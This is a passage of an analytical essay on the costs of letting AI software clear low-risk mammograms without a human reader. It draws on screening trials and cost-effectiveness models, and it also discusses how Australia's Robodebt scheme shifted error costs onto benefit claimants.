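AITIC, a Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested autonomous clearing in a paired design, applying two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, software called Transpara cleared the examinations it rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

| | Double reading | Clearing, with AI support for the rest |
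|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | 100% | 36.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract of the trial's paper, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), reports that recalls rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%) and that the strategy failed the non-inferiority test on this outcome. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes instead that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority.

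Clearing cannot have caused the rise in recalls or detection, because software that clears an examination can only prevent a recall or miss a cancer. Both increases must have come from the other part of the strategy, in which radiologists read the remaining third of examinations with AI support. A programme could use that support without clearing any examinations. To find out what clearing adds, researchers would need to compare AITIC's strategy with one that uses the same AI support but also has a radiologist read the low-risk examinations.

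The results also differed by type of image. In ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. In tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image of the breast, both stayed about the same and workload fell by 65.5%. The case for this strategy is therefore stronger in tomosynthesis, although it lacks the extra detections that make the overall result attractive.

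The extra recalls use up some of the time saved. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) allows one minute of a radiologist's time for a reading and 60 minutes for a recall. At those rates, AITIC's strategy saves about 1,270 minutes of reading per 1,000 women, but seven more recalls take up 420 of those minutes. In digital mammography alone, the extra recalls would take up almost two-thirds of the saving.

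The trial's net gain was about 30 cancers. AI-supported reading may have found about 40 cancers that standard reading missed, while missing ten that standard reading found among the cleared examinations. Or it may have found about 30 and missed none. The detection rates would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to work out how many cancers were missed because examinations were cleared.

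### Readings saved for each missed cancer

In a 2025 study, Hovda and colleagues ran a commercial system called Vara on 1,017,208 Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021 that radiologists had read without AI. Screening had found 5,977 cancers in them. If the software had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, it would have missed 107 of those cancers, or 1.8%.

Clearing 70% of the examinations would have saved 0.7 × 1,017,208 × 2, or about 1,424,000 readings. That is about 13,300 readings for each of the 107 missed cancers, or 222 hours of a radiologist's work at one minute per reading.

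Under the rule for reviewing a single case, if the reviewer makes no mistakes, a case should go unreviewed when its probability of being positive is below k / c_FN, where k is the cost of two readings and c_FN is the loss from missing, at this screen, a cancer that double reading would have found. Equivalently, examinations should be cleared when the readings saved per missed cancer cost more than c_FN. Suppose a radiologist's time costs 120 euros an hour, an invented figure, so that a reading costs 2 euros. Clearing 70% of examinations then has the same expected cost as clearing none if the loss per missed cancer is about 26,600 euros.

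That average does not show the large differences between the safest examinations and the rest. The last two columns of the table compare each row with the row above it, and the first row with clearing no examinations.

| Share cleared | Cancers missed | Readings saved per missed cancer | Readings saved per additional missed cancer | Break-even loss per additional missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
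| 50% | 21 | 48,400 | 48,400 | 96,900 euros |
| 70% | 107 | 13,300 | 4,700 | 9,500 euros |
| 80% | 200 | 8,100 | 2,200 | 4,400 euros |
| 90% | 423 | 4,300 | 900 | 1,800 euros |

Suppose a programme puts the loss from each missed cancer at 20,000 euros. Moving from clearing 50% of examinations to clearing 70% would save about 814,000 euros in readings but miss 86 more cancers, at a loss of 1.72 million euros. The programme should stop somewhere between 50% and 70%, even though the average break-even of 26,600 euros makes clearing 70% look worthwhile.

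So the cost model does recommend automating the low-risk end, but how far depends heavily on the price of a miss, because reading a mammogram is so cheap. Several corrections could move the break-even point:

- Radiologists' measured reading time averaged 41 seconds, not a minute. This lowers the figure for clearing 70% from 26,600 to about 18,200 euros.
- Human readers recall some healthy women, and clearing prevents those recalls. If they would have needlessly recalled 1% of the women whose examinations the software cleared, the time saved per missed cancer would rise from 222 to 288 hours, and the women would be spared the worry.
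- A programme that already reads low-risk examinations once, as in MASAI, would save only one reading by clearing them. A single reader would also have missed some of the 107 cancers, since only one of the two radiologists had flagged at least 40 of them. If that reader had caught 87, clearing would save about 8,200 readings per missed cancer.
- Some examinations are unsuitable for the software. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI did not read 10.4% of examinations because they met its exclusion criteria. These still need human readers, so the total saving is smaller.

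The loss from a missed cancer is the harm of finding it later, either when symptoms appear or at the next screen two years on. A low score does not mean that this harm is small. Of the 107 cancers, 91 were invasive, and 16 of the 87 invasive cancers with known lymph-node status (18%) had spread to the nodes, compared with 21% among the cancers in the top 3% of scores. Some of the cancers were not hard to see, since both radiologists had scored the examination 3 or higher in 12 cases.

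The best argument for clearing is that radiologists are scarce, so an hour of their time may be worth much more than their pay. The 222 hours saved per missed cancer would cover 222 recall assessments. In AITIC, the AI strategy recalled about seven more women for each additional cancer it found. At that rate, 222 more recalls would find about 30 cancers. The comparison is rough because it combines two countries and two AI systems and leaves out the harm to the roughly 190 women recalled without a cancer being found. Still, it suggests that a programme short of radiologists could detect more cancers by moving their time from the lowest-risk examinations to the most suspicious ones.

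The Norwegian data allow a more cautious estimate of such a gain. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 147 interval cancers, and radiologists had sent only 51 of those to a consensus meeting. If the software had sent the other 96, meetings would have covered 9.2% of examinations instead of 8.8%. In the best case, detecting those 96 would nearly make up for the 107 cancers missed by clearing examinations. But the women with the 51 cancers that did reach a meeting had either not been recalled or had been recalled and told that nothing was wrong, so consensus meetings would probably have dismissed many of the 96 too.

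The value of the saved hours also depends on radiologists' other work. In the 2026 study by Hovda and colleagues, radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spent 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce this to 4.5%. That would save one minute per woman screened, but each recall takes 60 minutes, so a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the recall rate would cancel the saving. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that AI-assisted screening will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

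A second Norwegian study, published in 2026, covered tomosynthesis. In a commentary on it, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) report that Moshina and others tested a commercial system on 30,724 past examinations. Sending radiologists only the high-risk ones could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found by screening. This share is higher than the 1.8% in the mammography study, but the difference could be due to chance, because 2.7% is only five to eight cancers if screening found 6 to 10 per 1,000 women. Tomosynthesis images also take longer to read than mammograms, so each avoided reading saves more time.

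### What paired and retrospective studies cannot show

Pairing makes a trial more precise, because each woman serves as her own comparison. The paired AITIC trial found a clear difference in detection with 31,301 women. MASAI's interim analysis included 80,033 women and found a slightly larger relative difference, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.052), as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

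A paired trial gains that precision but can't follow what happens to the cancers that clearing would miss. When standard reading found a cancer in an examination that the software had cleared, doctors could diagnose and treat it, so nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have become an interval cancer, remained harmless until the next screen, or never caused trouble. Any interval cancer that does appear was missed by both strategies, so interval cancers can't show which strategy is safer. Only a trial that assigns different women to different strategies, as MASAI did, can compare interval cancers between strategies.

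The same problem affects the extra cancers found with AI support. Once doctors have treated them, researchers cannot tell from a paired trial how many would otherwise have harmed the women, because there is no separate group in which similar cancers went undetected.

Radiologists' accuracy may also change once clearing becomes routine. In a paired trial, standard double reading still protects every woman, and radiologists may know this. In routine use, they would be the only readers of the remaining examinations, and cancer would be almost three times as common in those as in the examinations they read now.

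The retrospective Norwegian studies share most of these limits and have another. Hovda and colleagues ranked all the examinations and then cleared the lowest 70%, but a working programme must choose its cut-off score before it knows how the scores will be distributed. A cut-off from one clinic may clear too many examinations at another. The software's ability to separate women with and without cancer also varied between the ten Norwegian centres, from 0.896 to 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers ran Google's software live at 12 British sites, without letting it influence care, its cut-off needed recalibrating because the data had shifted.

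A programme that stops reading low-risk examinations also loses the evidence that standard reading provided in AITIC. At the Norwegian rate of one missed cancer per 6,650 cleared examinations, radiologists would have to audit about 20,000 cleared examinations for a 95% chance of finding at least one detectable cancer. With double reading, that would take 40,000 readings, or 667 hours. Detecting a rise in the miss rate after a software update would take many more readings. The programme would therefore have to rely on interval cancers and later screens to detect a problem, which would take months or years.

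Software updates make that delay more serious. Allegretto reports that AITIC used version 1.7 of Transpara. A different version may score the same examinations differently, so a programme can't assume that a cut-off chosen for one version is safe for the next.

### Rules on clearing without a human reader

European screening rules still generally assume a human reader. A binding national guideline governs the German programme in which PRAIM took place, where two radiologists first read each mammogram. Hovda and colleagues (2026) describe replacing one reader as the most radical reduction possible under current European guidelines on double reading and the EU's AI Act, which they understand to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They add that the Act's oversight procedures still need defining, and that the definition might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

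Vara has the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the EU, and a clinic can set it to label half of all examinations negative. Whether a screening programme may then leave those examinations unread depends on screening policy and law, not on the CE mark. Allegretto reports that the AITIC researchers call for more work on the legal and safety issues.

Britain is more cautious still. When the GEMINI results came out, Clarisse de Vries, one of the researchers, said the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI in the national breast-screening programme (SelectScience, *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*). The committee had judged the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity.

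A very large trial called EDITH should supply some of that evidence. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and has no results yet. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a budget of £10 million and nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes about 30 centres, each using one AI system chosen at random. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three arrangements:

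- two human readers without AI
- one human reader, followed by AI in place of the second
- AI first, followed by one human reader if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high.

In the third arrangement, readers see the AI's result, so a lone reader may anchor on a low score. Examinations with very high scores always get a further human review.

Under EDITH's standard, an arrangement may lead to no more than two additional recalls per 1,000 women, whereas AITIC's strategy led to about seven. The researchers regard detecting one additional cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain. They will carry out the main analysis before the interval cancers are known. They plan to enrol women until November 2028, and Britain screens every three years, so a full count of interval cancers will not be available before late 2031.

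At least one human will read every image in EDITH, so the trial cannot test autonomous clearing directly. Its third arrangement could still show how many cancers a single reader finds among examinations that the AI rates low risk, which is the figure a cost model needs most. If lone readers find almost none, the case for clearing becomes stronger, unless anchoring explains the result. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of the launch, 张 (2026), *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, the health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice.

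### Why reviewers of the evidence disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the three designs as one. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a panel says the MASAI results confirm a future role for AI-supported reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and triage tool, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. These two positions are compatible, but the AITIC researchers go further and suggest that programmes could safely use their partly autonomous approach.

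The review by Ciurescu and colleagues appeared in September 2026 but covers only work published by the end of 2025. It therefore leaves out the AITIC trial and the final results of MASAI, and describes interval-cancer results as still awaited. Adding AITIC would give the review a direct test of clearing, though from a single trial that failed on recalls and could not compare interval cancers.

Reviewers also give different weight to studies without random assignment. Ciurescu and colleagues combined five such studies and found that AI raised detection by 22% (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). In three randomised or paired trials, the combined increase was 13%, with a range from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that the non-randomised studies would be expected to show larger gains if their groups differed in ways other than the use of AI. A reader who trusts those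 studies will consider the benefit well established, while the trials alone give a promising but imprecise estimate.

Experiments can also make the software look better than it is. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in reader studies, where radiologists read mammograms for an experiment. AI did only about as well as radiologists when it was compared with their original readings in routine screening.

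A programme can use a much lower threshold of suspicion for clearing examinations than for flagging suspicious ones, so that fewer cancers are cleared by mistake. One common argument against clearing is based on accuracy at the flagging threshold, where Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that AI alone detects 73.3% of cancers and correctly passes 92.4% of women without cancer. That seems far too low for a machine working without a human reader. In the Norwegian mammography study, however, clearing half of the examinations would have lost only 0.4% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

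Ciurescu and colleagues object more convincingly that accuracy varies too much from study to study for one programme to rely on another's results. The software's average score for separating women with and without cancer was 0.890, but they would expect a new study to find a score between 0.731 and 0.960. A programme therefore needs to test the software on its own past examinations, with follow-up for interval cancers, before it chooses a cut-off.

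People who accept the same error rates can reach different conclusions if they value a missed cancer differently. With the Norwegian figures and a reading cost of 2 euros, someone who puts the loss from a missed cancer at 5,000 euros would clear about 70% of examinations. At 50,000 euros, clearing half would still be better than clearing none, but clearing 70% would not. At 200,000 euros, even clearing half would cost more than it saved.

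## Whose losses the model counts

The 1,500 euros assigned to stopping a valid claim have so far included everyone's losses. Suppose the agency bears only 100 euros, for reopening the file and paying late, and the claimant bears the other 1,400 in rent arrears, borrowing and worry. If the agency enters only its own 100 euros, the formulas still work, but they give a different allocation.

Stopping a claim now costs the agency 100 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the claim is invalid. Review costs 30 + 0.04 × 500p + 0.04 × 100 × (1 − p), or 34 + 16p. The agency therefore stops claims without review when p is at least 0.57, instead of 0.97.

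| Action on a claim with p = 0.60 | Cost to the agency | Cost including the claimant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 300 euros | 300 euros |
| Stop | 40 euros | 600 euros |
| Review | 43.60 euros | 66 euros |

By stopping this claim instead of reviewing it, the agency saves 3.60 euros and adds about 538 euros to the claimant's expected loss.

In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the narrower loss function changes the decision for only one group, the 395 claims of which 76% are invalid. The agency now stops them all without review and saves about 8,800 euros. About 90 more valid claimants lose their payments, which costs them about 126,000 euros, roughly 14 times what the agency saves.

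An agency's accounts can distort the decision even more. If the budget records every withheld payment as a saving, wrongly stopping a valid claim appears to save money. This violates Elkan's condition that a wrong decision must cost more than the right one, so the model's cheapest policy is to stop every claim.

### Pricing a missed cancer by its lawsuit

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) model American breast screening using the institution's own losses. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* considers a health-care organisation that receives a fixed fee per patient and wants to minimise its costs. It compares three strategies. In the first, a radiologist reads every mammogram. In the second, called delegation, software clears the mammograms with the lowest risk scores and a radiologist decides the rest. In the third, the software decides every case.

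Let R be the cost of a radiologist's reading, A the cost of the software, F the cost of following up a recall, L the expected litigation cost of a missed cancer, and π the share of women with cancer. The expected costs per mammogram are

- radiologist alone: R + F × (share recalled) + L × π × (share of cancers the radiologist misses)
- delegation: A + R × (share read) + F × (share recalled) + L × π × (share of cancers the software clears or the radiologist misses)
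- software alone: A + F × (share flagged) + L × π × (share of cancers the software clears).

The organisation first finds the lowest-cost score threshold for the two strategies that use software. It then picks the cheapest of the three strategies.

| Quantity | Value used |
|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 1.269 per 1,000 |
| Litigation cost of a missed cancer | $756,156 or $1,157,866 |
| Follow-up after a recall | $1,223.90 to $2,612.46 |
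| Radiologist, per mammogram | $167.04 |
| Software, per mammogram | $4.47 to $42.59 |
| Cancers the radiologist finds | 85.6% |
| Healthy women the radiologist recalls | 9.5% |

With the lower litigation and follow-up costs, the first equation gives a cost of about $423 per mammogram. Reading accounts for $167 of this, follow-up for $117 and litigation over missed cancers for $138. With the higher costs, the total is about $629.

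Ahsen and colleagues prove that the best strategy depends on how the share of women with cancer compares with F / L, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. It also depends on how good the radiologist and the software are. When the radiologist performs well, the lowest-cost strategy typically moves from the radiologist alone to delegation and then to full automation as the software improves. Automation always costs least once the software passes a certain level of accuracy, which is higher where radiologists are better.

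They tested the model on 25,657 mammograms from a contest for cancer-detection software, using the risk scores of 18 algorithms and a radiologist's original decisions. Cancer was more common in this set (1.10%) than in the population, so they drew 100 samples that matched the population's rate. For each algorithm, they tried 1,000 thresholds and compared the average costs of the strategies.

| Assumed software and litigation costs | Radiologist alone | Delegation with the best algorithm | Saving per mammogram |
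|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $497.92 | $343.69 | $154.23 |
| High | $553.10 | $456.53 | $96.57 |

The dollar figures are more useful than the percentages, because the paper gives the first saving as 30.1% in some places and 31.1% in another. Delegation was the cheapest strategy for most of the algorithms when costs were low, but only for the best four when costs were high.

The savings are probably too high, for three reasons. The $167 cost of a mammogram read by a radiologist appears to include taking the image, which is still necessary when software clears the mammogram. The researchers also seem to have chosen each threshold on the same samples they used to measure the savings. If they kept all the cancer-free mammograms, each sample contained only about 32 cancers, so one more missed cancer would add about $30 per mammogram. Finally, 1.269 per 1,000 is the cancer rate in the general population,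 whereas double reading in the AITIC trial found 6.3 per 1,000 women screened, and a higher rate makes clearing mammograms more expensive.

### Missed cancers that bring no claim

The equations don't include the woman's own losses. For a missed cancer, they include only the cost of a possible lawsuit. For a false alarm, they include only the cost of follow-up, not her worry or the experience of an unnecessary biopsy.

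Ahsen and colleagues define L as an expected cost that allows for the chance that a patient sues and the chance that she wins. The figure they use, $756,156, allows for neither, so the backtest treats every missed cancer as if it led to a successful claim. That amount is $485,348 adjusted for inflation, the average payment per *paid* claim in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The average covers obstetrics, surgery, medication and missed diagnoses of all kinds. Insurers paid nothing on 44% of the claims, and the study cites earlier findings that the great majority of patients injured by negligence never sue.

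A rough check confirms that this is too much. At $138 per mammogram, 40 million mammograms a year would mean about $5.5 billion in payments for missed screening cancers alone. According to the *European Society of Radiology (ESR) and American College of Radiology (ACR) report* on a 2015 summit, settlements and payouts for all medical malpractice came to just over $3.5 billion in 2014.

Correcting the figure exposes a deeper problem, which is that the organisation could save money by leaving every mammogram unread. In England, only 4% of people harmed in health care bring a negligence claim, according to *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*. If the same were true of missed cancers in America, and 56% of claims succeeded, the expected cost of a missed cancer, including legal defence, would be about $20,000. But by the paper's lower cost figures, having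 a radiologist read every mammogram pays for itself only if a missed cancer costs the organisation at least $262,000. At $20,000, the organisation would lose about $260 on each mammogram a radiologist read.

So the model's recommendation is sensible only because its litigation figure is far above what the organisation would expect to pay. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the figure of $756,156 corresponds to about seven and a half years, which may be more than most women lose when doctors find a cancer one screening round late. But the amount depends on courts and insurers, so a change in the law could alter the recommended allocation even if nobody's health changed.

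### Stricter liability for machines

American law hasn't settled who pays when software misses a cancer. Courts judge a doctor by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Software is a commercial product, so it may fall under product liability, which can be stricter. Ahsen and colleagues prove that higher liability for machines can lead an organisation to switch from automation or delegation back to radiologists alone.

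With the paper's lower costs and equal liability, the organisation should let software clear a mammogram if the chance of cancer is below about 1 in 2,280. If a cancer missed by software cost twice as much as one missed by a radiologist, the limit would fall to about 1 in 4,950. More mammograms would then go to a radiologist, even though the software and the radiologist were as accurate as before.

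Ahsen and colleagues suggest that governments could use this difference to slow automation until regulation catches up. They also argue that people may reasonably prefer a human decision even when the software is more accurate on average, for example because doctors know things that aren't in the records. But whenever the software is better, slowing automation leaves patients worse off because they get the less accurate reader.

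Stricter liability can also reward a review that achieves nothing. Suppose the higher rate applies only if no human has signed off on the result. On a mammogram with a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, a radiologist who always agreed with the software would reduce expected liability by $756, more than four times the price of the reading, without catching any cancer the software missed. Liability should therefore depend on whether the review could have caught the error. Judging that requires evidence such as the reviewer's accuracy on cases the machine gets wrong.

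### Counting the patient's health

Health economists usually measure patients' losses in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. To compare health with money, the analyst sets a value for one QALY and calculates the net monetary benefit:

QALYs × value of one QALY − costs.

In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) apply this to the British screening programme, valuing a QALY at £20,000 as national guidance recommends. They simulate women from age 50 until death, using accuracy figures from a Swedish trial in which AI and radiologists read the same mammograms. The table compares each strategy with the present system of two readers. All figures are per woman invited, except deaths from breast cancer.

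| Strategy | Change in cost | Change in QALYs | Net benefit | Deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | – | – | – | 1,545 |
| One reader and AI | −£31.07 | +0.00019 | +£35 | 1,506 |
| Two readers and AI | +£72.79 | +0.00023 | −£68 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | −£159.55 | +0.00009 | +£161 | 1,535 |

AI alone, with no human reader, has the highest net benefit even when the model counts the women's health. Less than £2 of its £161 net benefit comes from better health, and the estimate of the health effect is so imprecise that AI alone could leave women slightly worse off than they are now. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, it would have a higher net benefit than the present system unless a QALY were worth more than about £207,000.

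The choice looks harder when deaths are considered. Using AI alone saves about £12.8 million per 100,000 women compared with using one reader and AI, but 29 more of the women die of breast cancer. The saving is about £440,000 per additional death, and some people would willingly spend that much to prevent one. These deaths count for little in the QALY total, probably in part because it discounts future years at 3.5% a year and most of the years lost are far in the future.

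In an earlier model of the British programme, whether software should replace the second reader does depend on the value placed on a QALY. Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (2023), found that replacing the second reader with software called Mia would save £4.89 per woman and lose 0.00011 QALYs, which is less than an hour of healthy life. A payer that counts only money should buy the software. At £20,000 per QALY, the net benefit is £2.70 per woman, and it becomes negative above roughly £44,700 per QALY. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

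The conflict is sharper in Sweden. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) compared reading by two radiologists with several ways of using AI. Having one radiologist and AI read every mammogram saved €8,439 in screening costs and gained 8.8 QALYs. Letting AI alone read the low-risk mammograms, with one radiologist for the rest, saved €29,376 but gained only 5.2 QALYs. Compared with the first arrangement, the second saves about €5,800 for each QALY it gives up. A payer looking at the screening budget would choose the second, but anyone who values a QALY at £20,000 would prefer the first unless savings on cancer treatment made up the difference.

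Patients can also benefit from more automation than the payer wants. In a model of 10,000 women in Singapore, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026), AI alone missed 85 cancers, while two radiologists missed 144. AI alone gained 72 QALYs, but it also raised false alarms to 4,097 and increased costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. Abella reports in *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* that using AI in place of one radiologist gained 15.9 QALYs and saved 316,090 dollars. The researchers prefer this option. Moving from it to AI alone would cost about 29,700 dollars per additional QALY, so someone who values a QALY at more than that should prefer AI alone, provided that the model gives enough weight to the harm of false alarms.

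QALY models don't count everything that patients lose. Hill and Roadevin include the quality of life lost to false positives, but they count only costs to the health and social services, which leaves out women's lost earnings and travel costs.

### How Robodebt moved costs to claimants

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a benefits agency that left claimants' losses out of its decisions. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It used only arithmetic, with no learned model or risk score. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher,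 the agency demanded repayment unless the person could prove that they had declared their income correctly.

This fails, for example, for a student who earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and correctly claims benefits, with no earnings, for the other half. The student's average income over the year is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits and to owe money.

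The agency had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and its officers had examined files and asked employers for records. The Royal Commission found that the predicted savings depended on removing most of this human work (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Recipients now had to find evidence of their earnings from up to five years earlier, and those who failed could also face a 10% penalty. The agency's own pilot indicated that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

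In the cost model's terms, the agency reduced its review cost by making claimants do the review. To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose the agency in the benefits example sends a 2-euro letter to each claimant in the group where 30% of claims are invalid, and stops every claim whose holder doesn't send proof. Claimants with invalid claims have no proof to send. Of those with valid claims, 70% spend 80 euros' worth of time finding their proof, and the other 30% never find it.

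| Who checks the claim | Cost to the agency | Cost including claimants' losses |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker | 38.80 euros | 78 euros |
| The claimant | 23 euros | 356 euros |

The agency saves about 16 euros per claim, and the total cost more than quadruples.

Many of the costs that Robodebt placed on claimants eventually returned to the government. The scheme was planned to save A$4.7 billion (AAP News, *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*). The Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*), a net loss of A$565 million. The Commission did not try to measure the wider costs to society.

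In June 2026 a court approved the largest class-action settlement in Australian history, which raised the cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About A$1.76 billion of that total consists of debts that the government cancelled or refunded, as The Independent reports. Only the remaining A$600 million or so is a loss relative to the position before the scheme, because nobody owed the debts that the government gave up.

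Better estimates of error costs would not have been enough to prevent this. The averaging was unlawful regardless of how much it saved. A cost model also can't correct for information that officials hide from the people making the decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official deliberately misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another deliberately misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies.

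### Making the institution bear the loss

One remedy is to make the agency pay for more of the harm. Paying for part of it would be enough to change the agency's decision on the 395 claims in the 76% group. Reviewing them becomes cheaper for the agency than stopping them once each wrongly stopped claim costs it about 198 euros, 98 more than at present. For claims with higher scores, it would have to pay more.

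| Agency's cost per wrongly stopped claim | Scores at which it reviews a claim |
|---|---|
| 30 euros | never |
| 100 euros | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| 200 euros | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| 500 euros | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 1,500 euros | 0.17 to 0.97 |

Liability can add the missing amount to the agency's costs only if enough people sue. If 4% of wrongly stopped claimants sued, as with medical harm in England, and each recovered the full 1,400 euros, the agency's expected cost for each wrongful stop would rise by only 56 euros. It would still stop the whole group without review. Courts would have to award 35,000 euros, 25 times the loss, for the agency's expected cost to include the full 1,400 euros.

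Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. In the American claims that Studdert and colleagues studied, settlement came an average of five years after the injury, and administrative costs added 54 cents to every dollar of compensation. When a public agency pays, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who designed the system may have left long before.

Automatic compensation would reach people who never claim it. But the agency would have to know whom it had wronged, and it rarely learns this about claims it has stopped. Harm also varies from person to person. The minister responsible said at the same press conference that the Royal Commission had for this reason thought a general compensation scheme for Robodebt was not feasible. An earlier settlement included A$112 million in interest, or about A$260 for each of the 433,000 people in the case. No payment could undo the loss for the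 families of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Appeals can restore the claimant's payment as well as penalise the agency for the mistake. If each successful appeal costs the agency 250 euros, the agency will review the 76% group as long as at least 39% of wrongly stopped claimants appeal. The agency also learns from appeals which decisions were wrong, but only for people with the time and confidence to appeal.

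Robodebt shows that a right of appeal can exist without changing much. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed Australia's appeals tribunal among the checks that failed to hinder the scheme. To give appeals more effect, it recommended that the benefits agency alert senior officials to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish decisions with wider implications. It also recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery. In the model, pausing recovery moves much of the loss caused by a slow appeal from the claimant to the agency, which then has a reason to decide quickly.

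The agency could instead include claimants' losses directly in its decision rule, whether or not it has to pay them. This doesn't depend on lawsuits, and it protects people who never complain. If w is the weight on the claimant's loss, a wrongly stopped claim costs 100 + 1,400w euros. A weight of 1 gives the original 1,500 euros, but a weight of only 0.07 is enough to justify reviewing the 76% group. People who disagree widely about the weight can therefore still agree that these claims should be reviewed.

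This remedy relies on the agency to apply it to itself, even though the agency's budget still improves when it ignores the weight. Someone outside the agency therefore has to check the figures. The Royal Commission proposed a body to audit automated decisions. It also proposed publishing the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An auditor could start with the error costs, which fit on one page.

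### Budgets and other claimants

An agency can fairly reply that it has to protect its budget, and that money spent on one claimant is not available for another. The basic model already accounts for part of this by charging for invalid payments and reviews. The agency has a stronger argument if a euro does more good in the budget than it would for a claimant, for example by paying for a service that would otherwise close.

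Reviewing the 76% group costs the agency 8,800 euros and spares claimants 126,000 euros in losses. Skipping that review to save money would be justified only if a euro in the budget were worth more than 14 times as much as a euro lost by a wrongly stopped claimant. That is hard to believe of a benefits budget, which exists to pay people like them. The budget argument is much stronger for the 9,255 claims with the lowest scores, because reviewing them all would cost about 278,000 euros and also leave claimants worse off.

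British health economics builds this reply into its method, because the official value of £20,000 per QALY allows for what the health service could have done with the money elsewhere. In Hill and Roadevin's model, two readers plus AI gives women the most health, but each additional QALY costs about £317,000. At £20,000 per QALY, the same money would buy about 16 times as much health for other patients. A health service that refuses to pay for the third opinion therefore still counts the woman's loss, but weighs it against the losses of patients who would otherwise go without.

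When the agency pays an invalid claim, the claimant gains the 500 euros that the agency loses. A model that counted everyone's gains and losses equally would therefore put the cost of that error well below 500 euros. Most people would probably leave out gains from claims that the law doesn't allow, but that choice requires a judgement about who is entitled to what, even in a model meant to count everyone's losses.

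### When the same mistake costs people different amounts

Even the full 1,500 euros is an average. Suppose that four in five valid claimants have savings and would lose 300 euros in all if the agency stopped their claim, while one in five would lose their home, at a cost of 6,300 euros. The average is still 1,500 euros, but the best rule differs between the two groups.

| Total loss if a valid claim is stopped | Pay without review below | Stop without review above |
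|---|---|---|
| 300 euros | 0.085 | 0.838 |
| 1,500 euros (the average) | 0.167 | 0.966 |
| 6,300 euros | 0.385 | 0.992 |

Under the average rule, the agency stops every claim scored at 0.98 without review. When the claimant could lose their home, stopping the claim this way has an expected cost of 126 euros, compared with 55 for review. The average rule also wastes caseworkers' time by having them review claims scored at 0.90 from people with savings, which the agency should stop without review.

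For vulnerable claimants, the caseworker's mistakes cause such large losses that paying without review has a lower expected cost than review, even at a score of 0.30. Requiring two people to agree before stopping such a claim would make review worthwhile at lower scores.

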